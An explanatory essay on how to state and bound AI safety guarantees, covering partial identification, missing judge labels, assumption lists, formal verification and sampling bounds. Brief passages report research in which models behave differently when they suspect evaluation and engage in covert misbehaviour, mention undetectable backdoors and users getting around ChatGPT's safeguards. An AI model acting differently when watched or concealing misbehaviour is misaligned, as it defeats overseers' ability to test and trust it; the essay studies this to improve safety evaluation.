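# Stating AI safety guarantees: weaker assumptions and wider bounds

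## What a safety guarantee says and why its width depends on its assumptions

A safety guarantee for a language model is a bound on how often, or under what conditions, the model does something unsafe. An example is "At most one response in a thousand contains dangerous medical advice." Every bound rests on assumptions, for instance about the prompts people will send or the accuracy of whoever labelled the test responses. Strong assumptions give a narrow bound, but it may be false if one of them fails. Weakening them widens the bound and lets more people accept it. Most of the tools for working out this tradeoff come from econometrics, where economists have studied it systematically since about 1990 under the name partial identification.

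Readers often draw guarantees from developers' published test results, even when the developers state none. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests made in a single message. The conclusions a reader can draw from such a result depend on what the reader is willing to assume.

Suppose a company draws 10,000 prompts at random from those that users sent to its chatbot last month and runs them through the chatbot again. A judge, which is a second language model, is asked to label each response safe or unsafe. It labels 9,600 of them, 48 as unsafe. The other 400 have no label because the judge timed out or returned output that the scoring program could not read.

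The chatbot's failure rate is the share of its responses, over a stated population of prompts, that are unsafe by a stated definition. On one reading, that rate is 0.5% (48 of 9,600). Applying this figure to the chatbot in use next month requires four assumptions: the 400 unlabelled responses fail as often as the labelled ones, the judge is right or its errors cancel out, next month's prompts resemble last month's, and the chatbot behaves with real users as it did in the test.

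The same records support a much more cautious claim, that this judge would call between 0.48% and 4.48% of the chatbot's responses to last month's prompts unsafe. The lower figure counts all 400 unlabelled responses as safe (48 in 10,000), and the upper figure counts them all as unsafe (448 in 10,000). Sampling error aside, this claim requires little more than a random sample and accurate records. But its upper end is about nine times the figure in the narrow claim, and it doesn't quite tell people what they wanted to know, because it covers only one judge's opinion of last month's traffic.

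### More tests and better tests

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from testing finitely many cases. Its usual measure is the standard error, which for the 0.5% figure is √(0.005 × 0.995 / 9,600), or about 0.07 percentage points. A test a hundred times larger, with a million prompts, would cut that to about 0.007. But if the judge still failed to label 4% of responses, 40,000 labels would be missing, and the range, now 0.48% to 4.48%, would still be four percentage points wide.

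Economists call this kind of gap an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits Tjalling Koopmans with formalising the distinction between identification and statistical problems in 1949. Koopmans imagined an investigator who knows the complete probability distribution of the observations, which no finite number of observations can supply. Anything this investigator still cannot determine is an identification problem, while uncertainty that comes from having only finitely many observations is a statistical problem. Manski holds that identification is often the larger difficulty, and that easing it takes better data rather than more of the same data.

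Some recent work on AI testing uses the same distinction. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to alignment, roughly the question of whether a model's dispositions are the ones its developers intended. Two models with different dispositions can produce the same distribution of responses under a given kind of test, in which case more data from that kind of test cannot tell them apart. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives a medical example. One clinical system passes a question about a drug interaction straight to a model and returns its first answer. Another uses the same model but requires it to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently, and no number of tests on the model alone will show which behaviour a patient will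 encounter.

A tester can therefore look for identification problems before testing begins, without running the model. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026) proposes first asking whether the responses that a test protocol collects could, even in principle, distinguish between the possible values of the quantity of interest.

### Reporting a range

The *identified set* of a quantity contains every value that would still be possible, under the assumptions made, with unlimited data of the kind collected. For the chatbot, it runs from 0.48% to 4.48% if the shares in the sample are exact and we assume nothing about the missing labels.

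A bound is *sharp* if only another assumption or a new kind of data can narrow it. The range from 0.48% to 4.48% is sharp because every value in it, including the two ends, corresponds to some share of unsafe responses among the unlabelled ones. "Between 0% and 10%" is also true, but it is not sharp. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls a looser range like this an outer region. Outer regions are often easier to work out, and sometimes they are enough, as when a company only has to show a failure rate below 10%. But they don't use all the information in the data and the assumptions.

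*Partial identification* is the study of what we can conclude when data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range but not to one value. In Manski's example, three clinicians have incomplete records of their patients' survival. From these records alone, the probability of survival is between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first clinician's patients, between 0.2 and 0.6 for the second's, and between 0.5 and 1 for the third's. If we assume that the probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. This range is narrower than any of the original three, and the narrowest of those did not affect it. If the three ranges had no value in common, the assumption would be false.

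*Sensitivity analysis* means recomputing a conclusion while an assumption fails by a stated amount. Suppose the chatbot's unlabelled responses fail up to ten times as often as the labelled ones, so up to 5% of the time. Then at most 20 of the 400 are unsafe, and the failure rate is at most 68 in 10,000, or 0.68%. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, describes this as working from the top down. The analyst starts with a model that yields a single number, then relaxes its doubtful assumptions and collects the other numbers that result. Working from the bottom up, the analyst starts with the data alone and adds assumptions one at a time. Both approaches give the reader a set of estimates, each with its assumptions attached.

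### The law of decreasing credibility

In 2003 Manski described the trade-off between assumptions and conclusions with what he named the law of decreasing credibility: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the ..."

The law is close to a point of logic when the stronger assumption implies the weaker one, as the chatbot's missing labels show. If unlabelled responses fail exactly as often as labelled ones, the failure rate is 0.5%. If they fail at most ten times as often, it is between 0.48% and 0.68%. With no assumption about them, it is between 0.48% and 4.48%. Anyone who accepts that the two rates are equal must also accept that unlabelled responses fail at most ten times as often, so the 0.48% to 0.68% range cannot be less credible than the single figure.

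It gives no way to tell how credible a particular assumption is, or how much credibility is lost by strengthening "at most ten times" to "exactly equal". It also cannot rank "the judge is accurate" against "next month's prompts will resemble last month's", because neither implies the other. Manski acknowledges this, and reports that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines *credible* as believable and *believable* as credible. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) says that an econometrician cannot recommend one assumption over another, since what is credible depends on the context. The evidence for each assumption in a safety guarantee therefore has to come from people who know the judge, the users and the model.

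The approach does help people locate their disagreements. Two engineers who disagree about whether the unlabelled responses resemble the labelled ones can still agree on the range from 0.48% to 4.48%, and they then know that their disagreement is about the missing labels. They can also collect better data. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, acknowledges that better data can ease the dilemma but not remove it entirely.

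### From Frisch's bounds to Manski's

Researchers were deriving bounds of this kind long before anyone treated them as a subject. In 1934 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch studied a straight-line relationship between two quantities when both measurements contain random error. Call the measurements *x*₁ and *x*₂ and suppose that they rise together. The ordinary estimate of how steeply *x*₁ rises with *x*₂ is their covariance divided by the variance of *x*₂, and it comes out too flat, because the noise in *x*₂ dilutes the relationship. Running the calculation the other way round and inverting it gives the variance of *x*₁ divided by the covariance, which is too steep. The true slope lies between them:

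cov(*x*₁, *x*₂) / var(*x*₂) ≤ true slope ≤ var(*x*₁) / cov(*x*₁, *x*₂)

If both variances are 2 and the covariance is 1, the slope is between 0.5 and 2. Frisch called this range the possibility set and pointed out that the observed correlations give no reason to favour one value in it over another. Tamer notes that this is a sharp identified set, though Frisch did not use that term.

Jacob Marschak and William Andrews followed in 1944 with bounds on how firms turn inputs into output. They narrowed these by assuming that the best firm was between four and five times as good as the worst, which a reader who knows the industry can at least dispute. In 1951 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out what the probabilities of two events imply about the probability of their combination, formalising an idea that the logician George Boole had suggested a century earlier. If 30% of a town's residents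 smoke and 20% have a cough, the share with both is anywhere from 0% to 20%. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers, though Cochran later decided that the resulting values were too large to be useful.

This work had almost no influence on applied research before the 1990s, according to Tamer, who finds this puzzling. It may have been neglected partly because economists and statisticians treated identification as a yes-or-no matter, with nothing to report unless the data and assumptions fixed a single value. Ho and Rosen (2015), in *Partial Identification in Applied Research*, date the start of a unified literature to two papers by Manski. The 1989 paper dealt with missing outcomes, and the 1990 paper with the effects of treatments, where nobody can observe what would have happened to a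 patient under the treatment not given. Partial identification is now mainstream in econometrics, but by Manski's account it is still at the fringe of statistics, epidemiology and computer science, which is the home discipline of most people who test language models.

### Why false certainty pays

Koopmans and a colleague, Olav Reiersøl, warned in 1950 against choosing assumptions because they deliver a definite answer. Manski argues that researchers do it anyway because other scientists reward strong and novel findings, and the public rewards simple analyses that end in a clear recommendation. These rewards tempt researchers to hold assumptions much stronger than they can defend.

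*Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) named the result "incredible certitude" and classified its forms. One is conventional certitude, a prediction that people generally accept as true but that may not be. The main example in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) is the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the cost of legislation for the US Congress. In March 2010, the office and a congressional tax committee predicted that President Obama's health-care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over the decade, and gave no range. The economist Alan Auerbach had written that, for similar forecasts of tax changes, one could often honestly report a number twice or half as large.

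Another variety, wishful extrapolation, is a hazard for anyone reading a safety test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes a model's refusal of particular phrasings from a general tendency to avoid the harm, and argues that a benchmark score is evidence of the general tendency only to the extent that it carries over to reworded requests and new kinds of attack. Manski also describes how researchers who cannot credibly determine the quantity that matters report a different one that they can. For example, a tester might report the failure rate on a fixed public list of harmful prompts, which can be measured exactly, in place of the failure rate among users.

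Manski acknowledges that the evidence that incentives cause false certainty is anecdotal. Much of it comes from conversations. At a 1988 conference, for example, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected that clients need a point estimate and will not accept a bound. Manski also considers whether false certainty might do some good, such as sparing people hard decisions, and finds the case weak outside a few settings. The clearest exception is accounting. To allocate seats in the House of Representatives, the government needs one population figure per state, even though everyone involved knows the figures contain errors.

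### When a strong assumption is the right one

Plenty of scientists would reject the advice to start from the weakest assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reports that most thinkers see no reason to believe as little as they can when the evidence entitles them to believe more. That objection is aimed at the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that science need only get the observable facts right, but the same attitude can be applied to published bounds. Philip Kitcher challenges doubters to "give us a rival explanation" so that we can see whether it is serious. Larry Laudan similarly complains that arguments from underdetermination treat every logically possible answer as equally reasonable. A failure rate of 4.48% is logically possible for the chatbot, but it requires all 400 unlabelled responses to be unsafe, which hardly anyone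 would expect.

Kitcher's challenge is useful for testing a safety guarantee, partly because doubters can so often meet it. For example, the judge may have timed out on long, tangled conversations, and those may be the ones in which the chatbot misbehaves. That ordinary explanation is enough to make it risky to assume that the chatbot misbehaved exactly as often in the 400 unjudged conversations as in the rest, but it doesn't make it likely that the chatbot misbehaved in all 400.

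Assuming that a model behaves the same in tests and in use is a substantial assumption, and a tester has to justify it. The philosopher André Kukla pointed out that any theory has a rival which says that the world fits the theory only when someone is watching. The encyclopedia entry sets such rivals aside as a form of general scepticism, on a par with Descartes's deceiving demon. That seems right for planets, but experiments give us reason to take the rival seriously for language models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehaviour, while introducing the thought that it was under evaluation reduced it.

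Economists have had a similar argument. In *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, Rust (2014) contrasts Manski's worry that assumptions may be wrong with Kenneth Wolpin's reply that they may also be right, or close enough, and that researchers can test them. Wolpin builds detailed models of how people make decisions. He and Petra Todd fitted one to Mexican families who were not receiving a school-attendance subsidy, then used it to predict how the subsidy would affect the families who did receive it. The predictions were reasonably accurate. Rust mostly sides with Wolpin but concedes that there are still few clear successes of this kind in policymaking.

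The law of decreasing credibility gives no reason to doubt an assumption that has passed a test like that. In the chatbot example, the company's staff could likewise label the 400 missing responses by hand, to the judge's standard. If they found two of them unsafe, the total would be 50 in 10,000, or the 0.5% of the narrow claim, and the missing labels would no longer be a reason to doubt that claim.

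## Writing the claim and listing its assumptions

Nobody can put a bound on "the chatbot is safe", because the phrase doesn't specify what counts as a failure, who is using the chatbot or for how long. Loose wording can also make a modest result look like a strong one. The online essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* describes an AI agent that handles a charity's donor records and passes 10,000 tests without leaking any records. Someone might conclude that no leak occurred in those tests, that the agent passed the test suite, that it will not leak records in use, or that it cannot leak them. These conclusions need different kinds of evidence, and people often go from "no leak occurred" to "it cannot leak" without noticing that the second claim is stronger.

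### The parts of a claim

A claim that someone can check fixes six things: the system, the unsafe event, the population of prompts, the exposure, the threat model and the confidence level. Here is one for the invented chatbot:

> With 95% confidence, version 3 of the chatbot, running with its current system prompt and output filter, will break the operator's written medical guidelines in at most 5% of its responses to next month's users, none of whom is trying to make it fail.

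The *system* includes the model and its settings and safeguards, such as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before each conversation) and the output filter (a program that blocks some responses). If the company changes the prompt or the filter, its old test results describe a different system. The *unsafe event* needs a definition that two reviewers would usually apply the same way to the same response. "Breaks the written guidelines" is easier to apply than "harms the user" because reviewers can see the response but rarely learn what the user did next.

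The *population of prompts* is the set of prompts that the percentage is taken over. The company can only sample past prompts, but its claim is about future ones, and deployment can change what people do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million test miles without a failure. That record stops being a good guide if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

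The car example also shows why a claim needs a *confidence level*. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would drive a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time, so the record supports that bound with only 63% confidence.

*Exposure* is the unit over which failures are counted: a response, a user, a year. Suppose 0.2% of responses are unsafe and every user receives 300 responses a year. If failures are independent, the share of users who see at least one is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45%. If we assume nothing about how failures cluster, the share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 60%. At the lower end, a few users receive only unsafe responses. At the upper end, every unsafe response goes to a different user. A service that gives ten million responses a year produces 20,000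 unsafe ones in either case.

A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker can do and see. The claim above excludes attackers. To include them, its writer would have to state, for instance, whether an attacker can retry a prompt or inspect the model's internals. Such details matter in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

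### One prompt, average traffic and the worst case

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe response on one try and an unsafe one on the next. Write *p*(*x*) for the chance that the response to a fixed prompt *x* is unsafe, and *w*(*x*) for the share of traffic that *x* makes up. The failure rate is then the average

*F* = Σ *w*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

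over all prompts in the population. The worst case, *W*, is the largest value of *p*(*x*) among the prompts that an attacker is able to send. People quote all of these as "the" probability of an unsafe answer, and for one model they can be very far apart:

| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic | Chance of an unsafe response | Contribution to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 99% | 0.1% | 0.099% |
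| Question about a child's dose | 1% | 10% | 0.100% |
| Prompt crafted by an attacker | practically 0% | 90% | practically 0% |

The overall failure rate is about 0.2%, but it is about 10% for a parent asking about a child's dose, and an attacker's crafted prompt succeeds 90% of the time. Repeated tries raise these probabilities. If tries are independent, at least one of three attempts with the crafted prompt succeeds with 99.9% probability, and asking about a child's dose twenty times produces at least one unsafe response with 88% probability.

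A low overall failure rate limits how often common prompts can fail. No single term in the sum can exceed the total, so *p*(*x*) is at most *F*/*w*(*x*). With *F* at 0.2%, a prompt that makes up 1% of traffic fails at most 20% of the time. But for a prompt that makes up less than 0.2% of traffic, the limit is above 100%, so it could fail every time. Sampling from the logs therefore cannot bound the worst case, however large the sample. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme example, a model with a planted backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

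If a model fails at most 1% of the time on every prompt in a set, it also fails at most 1% of the time on any mixture of those prompts. This bound requires no assumption about how often each prompt will appear in next month's traffic.

### The assumption list

Suppose the company reruns its test a month later, after fixing most of the timeouts. It again draws 10,000 prompts at random from the previous month's logs. This time the judge scores 9,800 responses and flags 20, and people confirm that all 20 are unsafe. The judge detection rate, the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, is at least 0.80. Up to 5% of next month's traffic may be of a kind that isn't in the logs, for instance because the company is about to launch the chatbot in a new country. The operator will accept a failure rate of up to 5%.

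Dividing 20 by 9,800 gives 0.20%, which is well below the limit. An *assumption list* gives what else must be true for that figure to apply to next month. For each assumption, it includes the contribution to the bound, the evidence, and what would show that the assumption is false.

| Assumption | What it contributes | Evidence | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 prompts are a random draw from all of last month's logs | Lets the sample stand for the month | The sampling script | Some languages or topics are clearly rarer in the sample than in the logs |
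| The 200 unscored responses fail as often as the scored ones | Takes up to 2 percentage points off the upper end | None yet | Reviewers label some by hand and find a higher share unsafe |
| The judge detects at least 80% of unsafe responses | Limits how many of the 9,780 unflagged responses are unsafe | A trial on responses that people had already labelled | Reviewers read 1,000 unflagged responses and find several unsafe ones |
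| At most 5% of next month's traffic is of a new kind | Limits the traffic on which the test gives no information | The share of new kinds in earlier months | A running count of unfamiliar prompts passes 5% |
| The remaining traffic fails at last month's rate | Carries the result over to the other 95% | Similar results in earlier months | The judge starts flagging familiar prompts more often |
| The chatbot behaves with users as it did in the test | Connects the test to deployment | Same version and settings, and prompts from real users | Live responses fail more often than test responses to similar prompts |
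| No user is trying to make the chatbot fail | Lets an average stand in for the worst case | Few suspicious accounts so far | One account sends hundreds of near-identical prompts |

There is no row for false alarms because people checked every flag, so the company measured the false alarms and doesn't need to make an assumption about them. The assumption that the judge catches at least 80% of unsafe responses is already weaker than assuming it misses nothing, and it is specific enough to test. If it holds, 20 flags imply at most about five missed unsafe responses among the 9,780, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of these should usually find none or one.

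The list also shows where more evidence would help most. If all 200 unscored responses were unsafe, they would add two percentage points, whereas the new kind of traffic alone would use up the operator's entire 5% if every response to it were unsafe. The company would do better to collect prompts from the new country than to run another 10,000 from the old logs. Such a list can also supply the premises of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

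### Proofs relative to a model of the world

A proof can cover every input at once, which would remove the rows about sampling and traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building safety guarantees this way and called the approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. The result is always conditional. If the world behaves as the model describes, the probability of violating the specification is at most some number, which may be zero.

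Some specifications need almost no world model. Suppose the company writes an output filter that blocks every response naming a dose above the adult maximum listed in a table, and proves that the code does this for every possible response. Even if the proof is flawless, the chatbot can still tell a parent to give a child the adult dose, or tell someone to take twice the dose on the packet. The company no longer has to trust a judge or a sample, but it has to assume that a response is safe if it names no dose above the adult maximum. To cover the child's case, the company has to add patients' ages and weights to the specification, and the world model must then relate what users type to who will take the medicine. Each repair like this makes the proof more relevant but adds an assumption that the proof cannot establish.

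Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a case much like this one. They write that a robust definition of "harmful" advice would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. A British research programme grew out of these ideas, and in its thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann writes more generally that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

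A guarantee can include uncertainty about the world model as a number. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. The value of ε has to come from outside the proof. A system that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, that is about 90% over 100 steps but about 37% over 1,000. This bound also assumes that the chance of a new error is at most ε however the earlier steps went. Without that assumption, the guaranteed probability is 1 − *n*ε, which is still 90% over 100 steps but zero over 1,000.

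### The critics and the reply

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool guaranteed that certain bugs would not crash the software, but not that the rover would land safely. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

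The harms that worry people most are also the hardest to model. Dickson's main example is proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, puts the gap at something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson adds that, for chatbots, whoever builds the model can't know whether a response will end up in a private email or a political speech, so they can't know whose mind to model.

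Dickson's objection applies to a system that Dalrymple and colleagues list among their example applications, which would verify that a given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. A reader's comment on Dickson's post says the objection attacks a proposal nobody made, since the actual suggestion was a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The comment is half right, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest such machines too.

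They reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, though doing so doesn't make them more likely to be true. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. It might, but the accurate model could be inside a neural network that nobody can audit. On their scale of world models, they rank an opaque learned simulator just above having no world model.

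Their suggestion for modelling human behaviour is more promising. The world model can allow a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the system is safe under all of them. This is a form of partial identification, so weaker assumptions again lead to wider bounds.

### What became of the programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, and David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

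Much of that plan has changed. The programme dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. It redirected the £18 million set aside for the team to software tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled a planned funding round for systems in which software controls physical equipment because, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser, and now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, is concentrating on cybersecurity first.

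The programme has moved to the area where Dickson agrees that proofs work, but this doesn't show that the critics were right, since the stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the politics. Software is a system of symbols, and a processor's manual is a far better world model than anyone has of a patient. Progress there has been quick. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. But even software proofs rest on assumptions about hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips.

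### A theorem with its limits written out

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has since worked on a guarantee about the kind of AI system that training produces. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) separate what they prove from what they only argue for. They use "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow deductively from their definitions and requirements, and "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for everything else.

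Their system is a Predictor, an AI that does nothing but assign probabilities to statements. Training pushes it towards the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed dataset and a broad set of starting beliefs, and never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. A guardrail consults the Predictor's own estimates and withholds any answer that would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. The danger is a Predictor that underestimates harm so consistently that the guardrail lets a harmful plan through. The theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

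probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If we sort all possible Predictors into bands by their score on the training objective, *R* is the largest dangerous share of any band before training starts. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over bands is too. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. If *C* were a million instead, the bound would be 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

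So the safety argument depends on *C* and *R* being small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors, and *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that can do severe damage only if the Predictor misjudges 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration and stress that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the share could be as high as one in a hundred, because a single flaw could cause all the errors.

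Bengio and colleagues also list what their theorem does not cover: misuse of an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, hostile queries, and interactions among several Predictors. The theorem measures harm by the ideal reasoner's probabilities, so the guarantee misses any hazard that the dataset contains too little information to reveal. The argument also needs a separate condition, that the guardrail would keep total risk acceptable even with a perfect Predictor. Checking answers one at a time does not ensure this, because many small risks can add up.

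They also describe a test, the equivalent of an assumption list's last column. Testers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not establish it.

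## Sampling error: what a finite number of tests supports

In the chatbot company's second test, people confirmed that 20 of the 9,800 scored responses (0.20%) were unsafe. Because of sampling error, the true failure rate could be higher. The standard way to calculate how much higher it could be is the exact binomial bound, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

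Suppose that each of *n* test responses is unsafe with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The probability of exactly *k* failures is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* responses fail. Adding up these terms from *k* = 0 to *k* = *x* gives the probability of at most *x* failures, which falls as *p* rises. The Clopper–Pearson 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

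Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing from *k* = 0 to *x*

For 20 failures in 9,800 tests, the solution is a failure rate of about 0.30%. A chatbot with that failure rate would average about 29 failures per set of 9,800 tests, and would have 20 or fewer in only one set out of 20.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not how likely this particular bound is to be correct. Whatever the true failure rate, the bound falls below it only when a test produces unusually few failures for that rate, which happens in at most 5% of tests.

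With no failures at all, the sum has a single term and the equation becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Its solution is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate when *n* independent tests produce zero failures. So 10,000 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.03%, and supporting a claim of at most one in a million takes about three million. The standard error isn't useful here because its formula gives zero when there are no failures, which would wrongly imply that the chatbot never fails.

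Every failure makes a given claim more expensive to support:

| Failures found | 95% upper bound if there were 10,000 tests | Tests needed to support "one in a million" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.047% | 4.7 million |
| 5 | 0.105% | 10.5 million |
| 20 | 0.29% | 29 million |

These bounds are one-sided, which suits a claim of the form "at most". Many published intervals are two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For those, zero failures give an upper bound of about 3.7/*n*.

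### What even this bound needs

If the company draws each prompt at random from the logs and takes one response to it, every draw's chance of failing equals the overall failure rate, even if some prompts are riskier than others. The draws also have to be independent, the system has to stay the same throughout, and nobody can have used the test prompts to improve it.

Independence fails when prompts come in clusters. Suppose the company samples 500 users and takes 20 prompts from each, and all 10,000 responses are safe. If the responses to any one user tend to be all safe or all unsafe, the test is closer to 500 independent draws than to 10,000. In the extreme case, where they always are, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 20 times the 0.03% that the rule of three gives for 10,000 independent draws.

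Sampling many responses to a few prompts causes the same problem, because small changes of wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, would answer a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in eight million tries, but 28% of the time for the riskiest rewording. Ten thousand harmless responses to the original question would support a bound only for that wording.

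Testers also can't easily guarantee that the system stays the same, because companies update chatbots often. If the company edits the system prompt halfway through 10,000 tests without a failure, only 5,000 of them apply to the current version, and the bound doubles to 0.06%. Outside testers may not know about such a change, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name.

Reusing test prompts does more damage. Suppose the company adds an instruction to the system prompt for each of the 20 failures it found, then reruns the same prompts and finds no failures. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.03%, but the chatbot might fail on new prompts as often as before.

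Picking the best of several versions has a similar effect, even if nobody reads the prompts. If 20 versions each fail slightly more than 0.03% of the time, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. If they fail independently, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes them all, and a company that released that version with a claimed failure rate of at most 0.03% would be wrong. The company can correct for this by dividing the 5% allowed chance of error by the number of versions, which raises the bound for a test with no failures to 0.06%. It could also test the chosen version on a fresh set of prompts.

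The 0.30% figure for the chatbot allows only for sampling error. Later sections deal with the unscored responses, the judge's mistakes and changes in traffic.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

At ten million responses a year, a failure rate of 0.03% would still mean 3,000 unsafe responses. For severe harms, a company may need to show that the rate is much lower, and few can afford to label three million responses. Researchers have found ways to assess rarer failures with fewer tests, but each relies on an extra assumption.

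A test can record how likely each prompt is to produce an unsafe response, instead of whether it did so once. The two measures can give very different results. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most probable answer, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

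*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. It converts each prompt's probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions, if we plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above them, the points fall roughly on a straight line. The paper fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to higher scores.

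Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the riskiest prompt's probability of failure. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 fails with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will fail with probability 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 with probability 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%.

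The method assumes that the tail has this shape, called a Gumbel tail, and that the ten highest scores are far enough out to show it. It also assumes that the larger set comes from the same population as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study how the method performs when traffic changes.

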